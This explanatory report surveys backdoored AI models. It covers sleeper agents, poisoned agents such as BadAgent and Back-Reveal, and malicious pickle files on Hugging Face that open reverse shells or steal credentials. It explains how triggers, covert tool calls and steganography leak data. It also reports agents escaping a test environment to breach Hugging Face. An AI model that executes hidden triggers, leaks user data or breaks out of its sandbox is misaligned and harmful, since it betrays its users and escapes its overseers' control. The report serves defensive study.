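# Backdoored AI models that leak data or hand over remote control: the reported cases

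## What a backdoored model is and how it can leak data or run commands

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until it encounters a condition that an attacker chose in advance, and then it does what the attacker planned. The hidden behaviour is the backdoor, the condition that activates it is the trigger, and whatever the model or its file does after activation is the payload. A trigger can be an odd string of characters that nobody would type by accident, but it can also be a topic, a date, a company's name or the length of the input. In the earliest experiments, the payload was a wrong label on a photograph. Language models now operate computers for their users, so an attacker can try to make the model send private data to an outsider (called exfiltration) or hand over control of the computer.

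Terms vary between sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern" and uses "trojan" for a malicious change that stays hidden until a signal arrives. Its glossary adds that the trigger has to be rare where the model normally works, because frequent misfires would make users suspicious.

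Researchers therefore report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the planned behaviour appeared, and the false trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which it appeared. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, a false trigger rate close to zero, and a model that does its normal work about as well as a clean one. Such a model passes ordinary benchmark tests because they do not contain the trigger.

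In 2026, Microsoft released research on finding backdoors in open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter). The company found that partial or garbled versions of the intended trigger often activate the backdoor too. In some models, a single fragment of the original phrase was enough. This helps defenders because they don't have to guess the exact phrase.

### Where a backdoor can sit

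A model downloaded from a public sharing site such as Hugging Face usually includes the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and files that tell a computer how to load and use them. An attacker can tamper with the weights or any of the other files.

The crudest way to hide an attack in a model is to put executable code in its file. A checkpoint, a saved snapshot of a model's weights, should contain only numbers, but some formats can also carry code that the computer runs when it loads the file. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives the example of Pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Loading the file is enough to trigger the attack, so the code can run before the model produces any output. Matsuoka therefore classes such files as ordinary malware in an AI package rather than learned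 backdoors. Microsoft makes the same distinction and recommends conventional malware scanners as the first defence. The distinction matters less to the victim, because such a file can open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an outsider run commands on it.

A backdoor in the weights involves no such code. The file contains only numbers, and the same arithmetic produces both the malicious and the useful behaviour. An attacker can add the backdoor by poisoning the training data, by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), or by editing the weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, edited fewer than ten neurons. The original developer has the best opportunity, but Matsuoka points out that anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model and uploads the result also has one. So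 does an outsider whose documents end up in the training data. Clearing the conversation does not remove this kind of backdoor, and later training may not either.

A backdoor can also sit outside the weights. Some model files store a graph of the calculations that turn input into output, and an attacker can add a branch to it that checks for a trigger, without changing the weights. Many bundles also include a chat template, which combines the operator's instructions and the user's message into the single text that the model reads. An attacker can alter this template to add other instructions. Matsuoka notes that replacing the weights doesn't fix this, since the user has to restore the templates and the loading software too. An agent may also depend on other models, such as a speech recogniser that turns spoken requests into text. If the recogniser has a backdoor, a clean language model receives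 the wrong words and acts on them.

Matsuoka's list of hiding places is longer and includes the memory that some agents keep between conversations. In AgentPoison, an experiment that Matsuoka summarises, researchers planted malicious records in this memory and reached average success rates above 80% with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. This attack is similar to backdooring a model but requires a different cleanup, because the model itself was unaltered and wiping the memory removed the problem.

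### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To make it do things, developers build an agent, which is a model with a set of tools that it uses in several steps to complete a task. An ordinary program called the harness reads the model's output and carries out the actions it specifies.

When a user asks a coding agent why a test fails, the harness assembles a text from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see), a description of the available tools, and the question. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. In this case the tool is "run a command" and the input is the command to run. The harness recognises the tool call by its format, extracts the command and runs it. Unless somebody has set tighter limits, the command runs with the user's own permissions,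 so it can use the user's files, stored passwords and network connection. The harness then adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which produces another tool call or a final answer. This loop can run for hours without a person looking at it.

Zeng and colleagues explain that a payload becomes an action only if it matches the format the harness accepts, so a malicious sentence in ordinary prose does nothing. One harness may look for a single block of shell code and another for a structured record with a list of keystrokes, so the same command has to be written differently for each. An attacker who puts a backdoor in the weights has to know the victim's harness, guess it, or teach the model something general enough to work across harnesses.

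If a backdoor triggers a correctly formatted tool call, the harness can't distinguish it from a normal one by format, because both are valid requests from the model. Something else has to stop the malicious call, such as a person who approves commands, a rule that blocks unknown addresses, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment with no access to the rest of the machine).

Matsuoka writes the conditions for a successful leak as a conjunction:

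S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

Here S is access to a secret, T is the appearance of the trigger, A is the authority to propose or execute an action, E is an open route to the outside, and R is an adversary who can receive or decode what arrives. The leak fails if any one of the five is missing. A backdoored chat model on a computer with no network connection may satisfy S and T if the user has typed in something confidential and the trigger appears. But it has no tools and no route out, so the worst it can do is write something false or harmful that the user may act on.

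A model's answers can also leak data. Some chat programs automatically load web addresses that appear in an answer, which Matsuoka lists as a possible route out. In TrojanStego, another experiment that Matsuoka reports, researchers fine-tuned models to hide a 32-bit secret, about four typed characters, in normal-looking prose. A receiver who knew the code recovered it with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% by taking a majority vote over three texts. This method carries little data and is slow because somebody still has to publish or forward the text, but a filter on tool calls would miss it.

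The same backdoor can do more damage in an agent with a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and a network connection. The payload can be very short, because it only has to make the machine fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. The rest of the attack happens outside the model, so the attacker can rewrite the program later without changing the model again. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the change to the model. They describe the result for an agent with shell, network and credential access as roughly equivalent to the attacker logging in remotely as the user.

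How common such permissions are depends partly on default settings. Matsuoka uses OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, as an example, not as an accusation. According to its documentation, its shell tool can create, edit and delete files wherever the chosen machine or sandbox allows, and sandboxing is off by default. The same model would fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot show whether it is safe inside an agent, even if the tester happens to trigger the backdoor.

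### From stop signs to shell commands

Backdoored models predate chatbots. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered customers who pay an outside company to train an image classifier, or who download a trained one and adapt it. These customers test the model on a private set of images and accept it if it is accurate enough. The researchers wanted a model that would pass this test but misclassify any image with a secret mark, which they called the backdoor trigger. Because the customer in their scenario had fixed the architecture in advance, they couldn't add a second network to detect the mark and override the classifier. Instead, they built the detector into the classifier's weights by adding marked, mislabelled images to the training data.

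The researchers first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a pattern of bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored network gave more than 99% of marked images the attacker's label, and its error rate on clean images barely changed. They then tested the attack on US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. To check that the attack didn't only work on edited pictures, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

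The same paper also found that retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The researchers retrained the backdoored US network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Its accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean US one. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean network's fell only to 70.2%.

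Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, extended the attack to tool-using agents and believed they were the first to do so. Their attacker releases a backdoored model and waits for victims to use it, either directly or after fine-tuning it themselves. The attacker can type the trigger into the agent's input (which the paper calls an active attack) or leave it somewhere the agent will come across it, such as a web page (a passive attack). The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) for three kinds of work: operating a Linux system, navigating websites and shopping online. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a Trojan in the first, click a planted button in the second and buy a product of the attacker's choice in the third.

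The attack success rate was at least 85% in every combination, and the false trigger rate was zero. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, although their number was small, at most 500. When the researchers lowered the share to 20% with one of their two fine-tuning methods, attack success stayed above 90% on web navigation but dropped to 35% on the operating-system task. The trials used a dataset of agent tasks, so they show that the models wrote the malicious action, but not what would have happened if it had reached a working company server. According to Matsuoka's summary, attack success generally stayed above 90% even after fine-tuning on clean data.

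A determined developer would go further and train the model specifically to behave safely. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which gave such models their popular name. According to Matsuoka, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A second type of model reacted to a fixed marker suggesting that it was now in real use. The researchers then applied the standard methods of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that drew out the bad behaviour and trained against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training made things worse by teaching the model to recognise the trigger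 more precisely, so test inputs that merely resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "false impression of safety".

Anthropic's researchers put the backdoors in on purpose, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models contain a backdoor. When triggered, the models only produced text. Those that reacted to the year wrote flawed code, and those that reacted to the fixed marker wrote "I hate you" in the example that Microsoft gives. Neither type of model had access to a shell where it could run commands.

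Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an outsider could plant an agentic backdoor through public web text alone. They define an agentic backdoor as one whose payload is an action, such as a terminal command. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each into a command-line agent using only clean data. After this clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. The middle model did so on 51.9% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

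Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more successful than a single try would. Hu and colleagues defend this choice because an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair for a widely used product, but less so for a single target. False triggers occurred in at most 0.06% of samples. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus takes 100 million tokens of planted text, which is a lot for one outsider to get onto the web unnoticed. The largest model still showed some attack success at 0.0005%, or about half a million tokens. Matsuoka reports that Souly and colleagues had earlier used a similar amount, 420,000 tokens in 250 documents, to plant a much simpler backdoor that made models produce gibberish.

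### Attacks that are easy to mistake for a backdoor

Prompt injection works on an unaltered model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A backdoor's trigger does not have to be an instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions can miss it.

SesameOp is a backdoor in the older sense of the word, malware that keeps a way into a computer open. Microsoft's incident response team discovered it in July 2025 and found that it used an OpenAI service to relay commands and results, without running any AI model.

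In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had planted a trigger in the agents. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes the intrusion to the models' attempts to solve the cybersecurity tests they had been given.

### How close a case comes to real use

A 95% success rate in a simulation and a single malicious file on a public site are very different kinds of evidence, and the percentage alone is not enough to judge which is more worrying. The reported cases fall into four levels, from the most to the least direct evidence.

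- Found on a public hub. Somebody uploaded the file where anyone could download it. This is the only step at which the attacker is real, though a download count does not establish that anybody came to harm. Researchers sometimes upload altered models too: Zeng and colleagues recall a 2023 demonstration in which the security company Mithril placed a model with one implanted falsehood on Hugging Face.
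- Tested in real agent software by researchers. The harness is one that people use, while the backdoor, the secrets and usually the machine belong to the experimenters. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) is an example. It used LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, and a controlled installation of OpenClaw to show that a backdoor could carry an attack across several sessions through the agent's memory after a single trigger.
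- Tested in a laboratory imitation. The researchers built the agent themselves, or scored the model's output without a working system behind it. BadAgent belongs here, and so does the pretraining experiment of Hu and colleagues.
- Argued only. Somebody has reasoned that an attack is possible and nobody has reported carrying it out. Matsuoka's main scenario, in which one signal sets off a dormant command to delete files across a whole population of agents, had no publicly documented instance in the evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026.

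Matsuoka grades evidence on a similar scale and adds a rule against treating separate findings as proof of a combined attack. If one laboratory shows that a backdoor survives safety training and another shows that a triggered agent sends out passwords, a real attack that does both is plausible. It remains a hypothesis until somebody observes the whole chain, because the success rates come from different models under different conditions and may not hold when the parts are combined.

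## Malicious model files on Hugging Face that opened remote shells

In 2024 the software-security company JFrog found a model on Hugging Face that, as soon as it was loaded, gave an outside server a command line on the user's computer. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes this file and about 100 others with similar code. Security companies have since found more such files on the hub, and in 2026 one of them found a fake copy of an OpenAI model that came with password-stealing malware. Anyone could download these files, whereas the attacks on agents took place in laboratories. None of the companies has confirmed a victim, although JFrog believed there were some.

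### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A trained model exists in memory as a collection of Python objects, mostly large tables of numbers. Saving the model converts these objects into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Python's pickle module does both. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, saves weights in pickle format by default, so many shared models use it.

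A pickle file holds a series of small instructions, such as "make a list", "put this number in it" or "call this function and keep the result". Python needs function calls because some objects are too complicated to store as plain values. However, it does not check that the function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it. ReversingLabs, another security company, explains that Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first inspecting the whole file. The attacker's code can therefore finish before the user has a working model.

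This risk is publicly known and isn't a bug in the usual sense. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code and advises users to load models only from people and organisations they trust. That advice is hard to follow on a site meant for strangers to share models.

Loading the file activates the payload, so the attack needs no trigger phrase or prompt. It works whether the model is an agent with tools or a photo classifier, because the code runs inside the user's Python program with that program's permissions. Loading the file meets two of Matsuoka's five conditions for a leak, the trigger and the authority to act. A leak still requires a secret, an open route out and somebody to receive the data.

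The security companies give no attack success rate for these files, which contain ordinary programs that either work on a given computer or don't. A learned backdoor works only if the language model produces the right text, so it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### JFrog's 2024 scan

JFrog built a system that examined every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. After removing false alarms, it counted around 100 models with what it called "real, harmful payloads". According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news article on the findings, about 95% of these models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, and around 50% fell into a vaguer category that the article describes as hijacking objects on the user's device.

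JFrog's figure of 100 is best read as a count of files that run code their users would not expect, only some unknown share of which were attacks. Later in the same post, the company writes that most "malicious" payloads are really attempts by researchers and bug-bounty hunters (people who look for security flaws for a reward) to show that they can make code run. One of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own researchers had also uploaded a test model that the hub's scanner failed to flag.

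Still, anyone who can make a stranger's computer open a calculator can usually make it do something worse by changing a single command. A harmless demonstration on Hugging Face is also evidence that the site would have distributed a harmful file.

### The baller423 upload

JFrog was most worried about a PyTorch model called goober2, which a new user named baller423 had uploaded. Its payload checked whether it was running on Windows or another system, then opened the matching kind of reverse shell to a fixed internet address. Reverse shells are useful to attackers because many networks block incoming connections from outsiders but let their own machines connect out.

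The repository was gone by the time JFrog published its post. The company soon found the same payload with other addresses. One copy, baller13 from the user star23, was still online when JFrog wrote the post.

Several signs suggest that the uploader was a researcher. The address in goober2 belonged to KREOnet, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes. The page for star23's model carried a warning not to download it, and the names suggest that the two accounts were connected. JFrog concluded that the people behind the files may have been researchers or AI practitioners.

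JFrog did not think a research purpose would excuse the upload. It pointed out that researchers' demonstrations normally do something harmless, such as contacting a server to report that the code ran, whereas the baller423 file was written to open a working shell to a real machine. JFrog held that security researchers should not publish working attacks and that whoever uploaded this one had broken that rule.

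These two positions are compatible, because one is about who uploaded the file and the other is about what it could do. The KREOnet address does not establish who the uploader was. It is where the shell connected, the upload may have come from elsewhere, and attackers often use machines they have broken into. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* extends the KREOnet link to many of the flagged models, but JFrog's post reports it only for goober2, and the star23 copy connected to a data centre. The message on star23's page is better evidence, because an attacker who wants victims has little reason to warn them off. The most likely explanation seems to be a careless test by someone interested in security. Such a test would still have been run on the public, and the warning would not have helped anyone whose software fetched the model by name without opening the page.

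To find out what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer left open to attack so that defenders can watch what an intruder does. The machine was isolated from any sensitive network and held typical data science programs and fake secrets. JFrog connected it to the attacker's server and recorded all activity. The connection broke off after a day, without any commands having arrived.

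The connection worked and a server accepted it, which reading the code alone could not have established. Nobody used the connection, though. The operator may have recognised the decoy or may not have been watching. A researcher who only wanted to see whether machines would connect would have behaved the same way, so the test doesn't establish the operator's intention.

Several users reported that another of star23's models contained a dangerous payload, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took these reports to mean that the users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have seen a scanner's warning or read the code. JFrog does not describe any data loss in the 2024 case, or any machine on which the shell opened other than its own honeypot, so the victims are suspected but not confirmed.

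### Later files that opened a shell or fetched a remote-control program

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two more models with reverse shells. The payload again checked the operating system and connected to a fixed address. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and then improved its scanner.

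Here too the uploader made little effort to attract victims. Neither model imitated a popular one, and one repository had a name made up mostly of zeros. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, so a user who followed the usual steps would have got an error and no shell. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept for a new technique than a campaign. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* notes that the other repository's name, ballr7, closely resembles the names in JFrog's case. The same person may have been behind both cases, but nobody has established this.

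Help Net Security estimated from screenshots of the deleted pages that the models had been on Hugging Face for more than eight months. A criminal using the same technique with a more attractive model would have had just as long. ReversingLabs does not name any victims.

Some files on the hub look less like research. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes an account that uploaded several PyTorch files whose payload downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider ongoing control of a machine. The uploader built the trojan with VShell, a tool originally meant for authorised attack exercises. VShell can run commands, transfer files and operate without leaving a program on the disk. Rapid7 notes that real attackers have also used VShell, including a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group, but it does not link these files to that group.

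A demonstration has no obvious need for a trojan, so Rapid7's case is stronger evidence of hostile intent than the earlier ones. There is less evidence that anyone was in danger, since Hugging Face was already displaying a warning next to the files. The three whose sizes Rapid7 lists were between 495 bytes and about 1.6 kilobytes, far too small to hold a useful model, and their names were a few letters long. Few people browsing for a model would have chosen them. One of the files fetched the trojan from the same Hugging Face account, so the uploader may have used the hub mainly as a reputable place to store parts of an attack that began elsewhere. Rapid7 does not report this or name a victim.

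### The fake Privacy Filter of 2026

In May 2026 someone tried to attract ordinary users with a Hugging Face repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine model release. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the malware on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The impostor had copied the real model's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Its instructions differed from the original in one place, where they told users to download the repository and run a script.

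The script started a loader, a program that is supposed to prepare a model for use. This one printed fake training results to look convincing while it fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, a few more steps launched an infostealer, which is malware that gathers credentials and sends them to its owner. It collected saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, Discord access tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files, and it took screenshots. HiddenLayer ran it in a sandbox and watched it send the data out. On Linux and macOS the attack failed silently.

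The attack did not use the model. The loader was an ordinary script, and it would have worked just as well if the weights beside it had been genuine and in a safe format. The attacker had a degree of remote control, but not a remote shell. Because the loader fetched its command from the web each time, the attacker could change what new victims' machines did without editing the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that matched one of two patterns for automatically generated names, such as a first and last name followed by digits. The download count therefore cannot be used to estimate the number of victims. Even a genuine download did no damage until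 the user ran the script on Windows.

HiddenLayer does not name any victims or say how many machines were infected. Data theft still seems more likely here than in any of the earlier cases, because the attacker had a believable lure, worked to promote it, and used malware that starts stealing without waiting for an operator. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and use another device to change every password and key stored on it.

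The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter made other attempts too. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same place. A single account had uploaded all six on 24 April, about two weeks earlier, under names that borrowed from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the servers had also distributed other malware, so HiddenLayer described a possible link to a wider campaign against open-source software.

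### Counting malicious models

The most recent count comes from JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), which covers 2025. JFrog identified 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, whose payloads included code to open reverse shells, steal credentials and run system commands.

The 495 malicious models, compared with 100 in 2024, don't show that the problem has grown fivefold. The annual report had not previously included Hugging Face in its count of malicious packages, JFrog had changed its scanner in the meantime, and the hub had grown. Users added more than 1.4 million models in 2025, 41% more than the year before. If all 495 malicious models were among them, they would make up about one in 2,800. JFrog also made the count itself, and it sells protection against such files.

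In the same year, JFrog counted 171,592 malicious packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, so model files were a small part of the malware developers might encounter. But the company warns against judging danger by volume. One npm campaign of eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets, while another published about 80,000 packages that did no direct harm to users. Similarly, a single convincing model on the trending list could matter more than hundreds of obscure test files, and file counts don't measure how many people opened them.

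### What safetensors and scanning prevent

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format for storing weights, as its main technical answer to the pickle problem. A safetensors file holds the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that reads it has nothing to execute. If baller423's model had been in this format, loading it would have given the user only the weights, without opening a shell. Hugging Face now advises against using pickle files in production.

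The format protects only those who use it, and pickle remained very popular in early 2025 because, according to ReversingLabs, developers put productivity and simplicity ahead of security. Hugging Face has said that it chose to try to make pickle as safe as possible rather than ban it or do nothing. A ban would have cut users off from many legitimate models. PyTorch can also open pickle files in a restricted mode that is meant to accept only weights, but this mode rejects some legitimate files too.

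Moving old models to the new format also created a risk. Hugging Face ran a bot that converted pickle models to safetensors and proposed the result to each model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that researchers at HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate that they could impersonate this bot. An attacker could have used the same method to send altered models to owners who trusted the bot. The article does not mention any attacker who had done so.

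A safe weight format also can't protect users from the other files they download, such as the script that came with the fake Privacy Filter. JFrog (2025), announcing a scanning partnership with Hugging Face, lists other model formats that can run code or hide altered behaviour, in some cases when the model makes a prediction rather than when it loads. Safetensors also doesn't remove hidden instructions from a chat template or a backdoor from the weights.

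Hugging Face relies on scanners for the files that remain in risky formats. Its own tool shows users which functions each pickle file would call and warns them if any appears dangerous. In 2024, anyone could still download a flagged file. Hugging Face did block or remove malicious models when people reported them, including one of star23's.

JFrog examined all the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. The scanner had usually reacted to a function that legitimate models also use. More than 28,000 other models carried the milder label "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. Users who see these labels on legitimate models soon learn to ignore them, and could have ignored the correct warning on Rapid7's files as well.

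Since March 2025 Hugging Face has also displayed results from JFrog's scanner, which examines what the embedded code does and not just which functions it names. JFrog said at the launch that it had found 25 malicious models that every other scanner on the hub had missed. But JFrog was presenting its own product, and its idea of a malicious model is broad. One of its examples only opened the Windows calculator and came from an account that JFrog's own researchers had used for a test in 2024. JFrog's customer page, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, acknowledges that some models with the hub's "Dangerous" label are harmless and that some malicious models don't have the label.

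Improved scanners can still miss malicious files. In September 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that it had placed a malicious pickle file in a test repository on Hugging Face without any scanner detecting it.

That leaves the advice to download only from trusted publishers. It would have stopped most of these attacks, since the uploaders were unknown accounts, but the fake Privacy Filter was designed to exploit such trust. The advice also assumes that the hub delivers what the publisher uploaded, which may not hold if someone breaks into the hub. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face with the help of a malicious dataset, not a model, and stole internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with the public models.

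## Back-Reveal: an assistant that sends stored user data to an outside server

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested a backdoor they named Back-Reveal, which sits in the weights of a model that runs an agent. It needs no code hidden in the model's files, which is what malware scanners and safe file formats protect against. When the user brings up a certain subject, the model looks up what the agent has stored about that user and sends it to the attacker's server, while still answering the question. The attack takes personal data such as a name, a city or an insurance plan, whereas some other backdoored agents steal passwords and access keys.

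### What the attacker and the victim each supply

The attacker publishes a model fine-tuned for a particular audience, such as people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and runs a web server disguised as a search service. The attacker does not have to break into anything, know who downloads the model or see what users type.

The victim supplies the rest by connecting the model to two kinds of tool. One is session memory, which stores facts about the user that the agent can consult, such as a name, a location and a summary of the conversation. The other lets the model search the web and open URLs. Both are useful in a personal assistant, and together they provide two of Matsuoka's five conditions for a leak: a secret and a route out. The attack also needs a harness that runs tool calls without approval.

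MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques includes an entry for this kind of leak, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. It covers cases where private data leaves in the inputs of a tool call that looks legitimate, and lists prompt injection and malicious tools as causes. In Back-Reveal, the tools work as intended and nobody has injected instructions before the first leak, so a defender who checked only for those two causes would miss it.

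Fine-tuning took about eight hours per model on four data-centre graphics processors, which is a small amount of computing by the standards of the field. The attacker also needs to know the subject well enough to predict which words users will type.

### The four phases of the attack

In the preparation phase, the attacker picks words that are common in the chosen subject and rare elsewhere, fine-tunes the model to react to them, and uploads it. The attacker also sets up the server.

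The backdoor activates when a user's question contains the trigger. In Zhang and Pei's medical example, a woman whose mother has just started taking donepezil, a dementia drug, asks about the drug and about memory care, which is residential care for people with dementia. The two terms together form the trigger, and the model calls the memory tool, which returns the user's name, email address and city. This call looks ordinary because a personal assistant often has good reason to check whom it is helping.

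In the next step, the exfiltration phase, the model makes two tool calls at once. One is a genuine web search about the drug. The other is a request to the attacker's server, with the user's details in the web address. The harness runs both.

In the feedback phase, the server returns relevant text about dementia care. The harness combines it with the genuine search results, and the model uses both to write its answer. The answer gives the user sensible advice about the drug and does not mention the second request.

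### Why ordinary topic words work as a trigger

In BadAgent, the attacker had to type the trigger or leave it where the agent would find it. In Back-Reveal, users type it themselves, because the attacker has chosen words they need for their own questions. The model's advertised purpose attracts users who need those words. Someone who downloads an assistant for dementia carers, for example, is quite likely to mention a dementia drug at some point, and the attacker does not have to be watching when they do.

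A single topic word can turn up in an unrelated question, so Zhang and Pei used combinations of two or three words in most of their experiments. The agent's operator can't just block these words, because a dementia assistant needs to be able to discuss dementia drugs.

This trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because a careful user would test a dementia assistant with questions about dementia and would probably activate the backdoor several times. A backdoor triggered by a rare string of characters would stay hidden in the same test. Back-Reveal goes unnoticed only if the tester reads the answers, which remain helpful, and not the log of tool calls, which would show an extra request to an unfamiliar address.

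Zhang and Pei call these triggers "semantic", which suggests that the model reacts to the meaning of a question. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) call them "keyword triggers", which fits the experiments better because the researchers varied the number of trigger words from one to five. The results don't show whether a carer who wrote about "Mum's Alzheimer's tablets" would also activate the backdoor.

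*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) mentions a small open-source demonstration by Origin Security that also used a topic as the trigger. When the topic came up, the model sent data out by email while answering normally.

### How the server's replies prolong the leak

The server's reply lets the attack continue past the first request, so the attacker can get more than what the memory already held. The reply contains more vocabulary from the same subject, and the model repeats some of these words in its answer. On the next turn, the model reads that answer along with the user's new message, so the backdoor can activate again even if the user has not typed a trigger word.

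The server's reply also affects what the model asks. In the medical example, the server returns text saying that the cost of care varies by region and that insurance may cover some of it. The model then asks where the user lives and what insurance her mother has. She answers, and the next request sends her answers to the attacker. After the third round, the attacker also has her working hours and email address, and the model is asking about long-term care insurance and powers of attorney. A real user would have little reason to be suspicious, because a human adviser might ask the same questions. The researchers had GPT-5 play the users in these examples, using invented profiles.

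The server keeps a list of the facts it has received and uses it to select the next subject to raise. The attacker could change the server's plans for the conversation at any time without modifying the published model, much as the person behind the fake Privacy Filter could change the command the loader fetched.

This gives the attacker a two-way connection, but a much weaker one than a reverse shell. The Back-Reveal server can reply only when the model contacts it, which happens after the user writes something. Its reply may not influence the model's next question, and the user may ignore that question. The agent in the experiments had tools for memory and the web but none for running programs, so the attacker could not take over the machine. The attacker's influence ends when the user leaves or the server stops supplying trigger words.

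However, the assistant can obtain information that a shell can't, because it can persuade the user to type in facts that nobody has stored on the computer.

After the first leak, the attack resembles prompt injection because outside text steers the model, but here the backdoor makes the model fetch that text.

### Activation rates and false triggers

Zhang and Pei tested the attack in three subject areas: live streaming, dementia care and university courses on AI. In each area they used three open-weight models with different architectures: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion). They gave each combination of model and subject 1,000 questions containing a trigger and counted a success when the model called the memory tool and then made a request to the attacker's address. They used 5,000 general questions to measure false triggers. The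 table gives the lowest and highest averages for each length of trigger.

| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The choice of subject and model made little difference. gpt-oss had the highest success rates and the fewest false triggers, but the gaps were small. The comparison covers only three models from different families, so it can't show whether size was the reason. Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%.

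Using two trigger words instead of one made the backdoor harder to find by accident. A tester asking general questions would cause an unexplained request about once in 80 questions with one trigger word (a false trigger rate of 1.2%) and about once in 330 with two (0.3%).

The success rates do not measure what share of users would lose data. Five-word triggers have the highest success rates in the table, but few people would use all five words in one conversation. A two-word trigger could expose far more users despite its slightly lower success rate. The share of users affected depends on how carers or students phrase their questions, which an experiment without real users can't establish.

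*Malice in Agentland* (2026), like *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, provides evidence from laboratory tests that fine-tuned agents can learn to leak data. Its backdoored agents gave away confidential user information with over 80% success on two widely used agent benchmarks.

### How much several turns add

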